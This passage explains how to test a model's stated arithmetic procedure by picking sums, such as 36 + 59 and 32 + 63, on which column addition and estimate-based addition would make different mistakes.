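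A stated procedure is harder to test, because the user has to find questions on which it predicts different mistakes from other procedures. For example, 36 + 59 and 32 + 63 both equal 95. A model that adds in columns can drop the carry in the first sum and answer 85, but the second sum has no carry. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit could answer 85 to either. A real test would need longer numbers and enough mistakes to compare how often each kind occurs.
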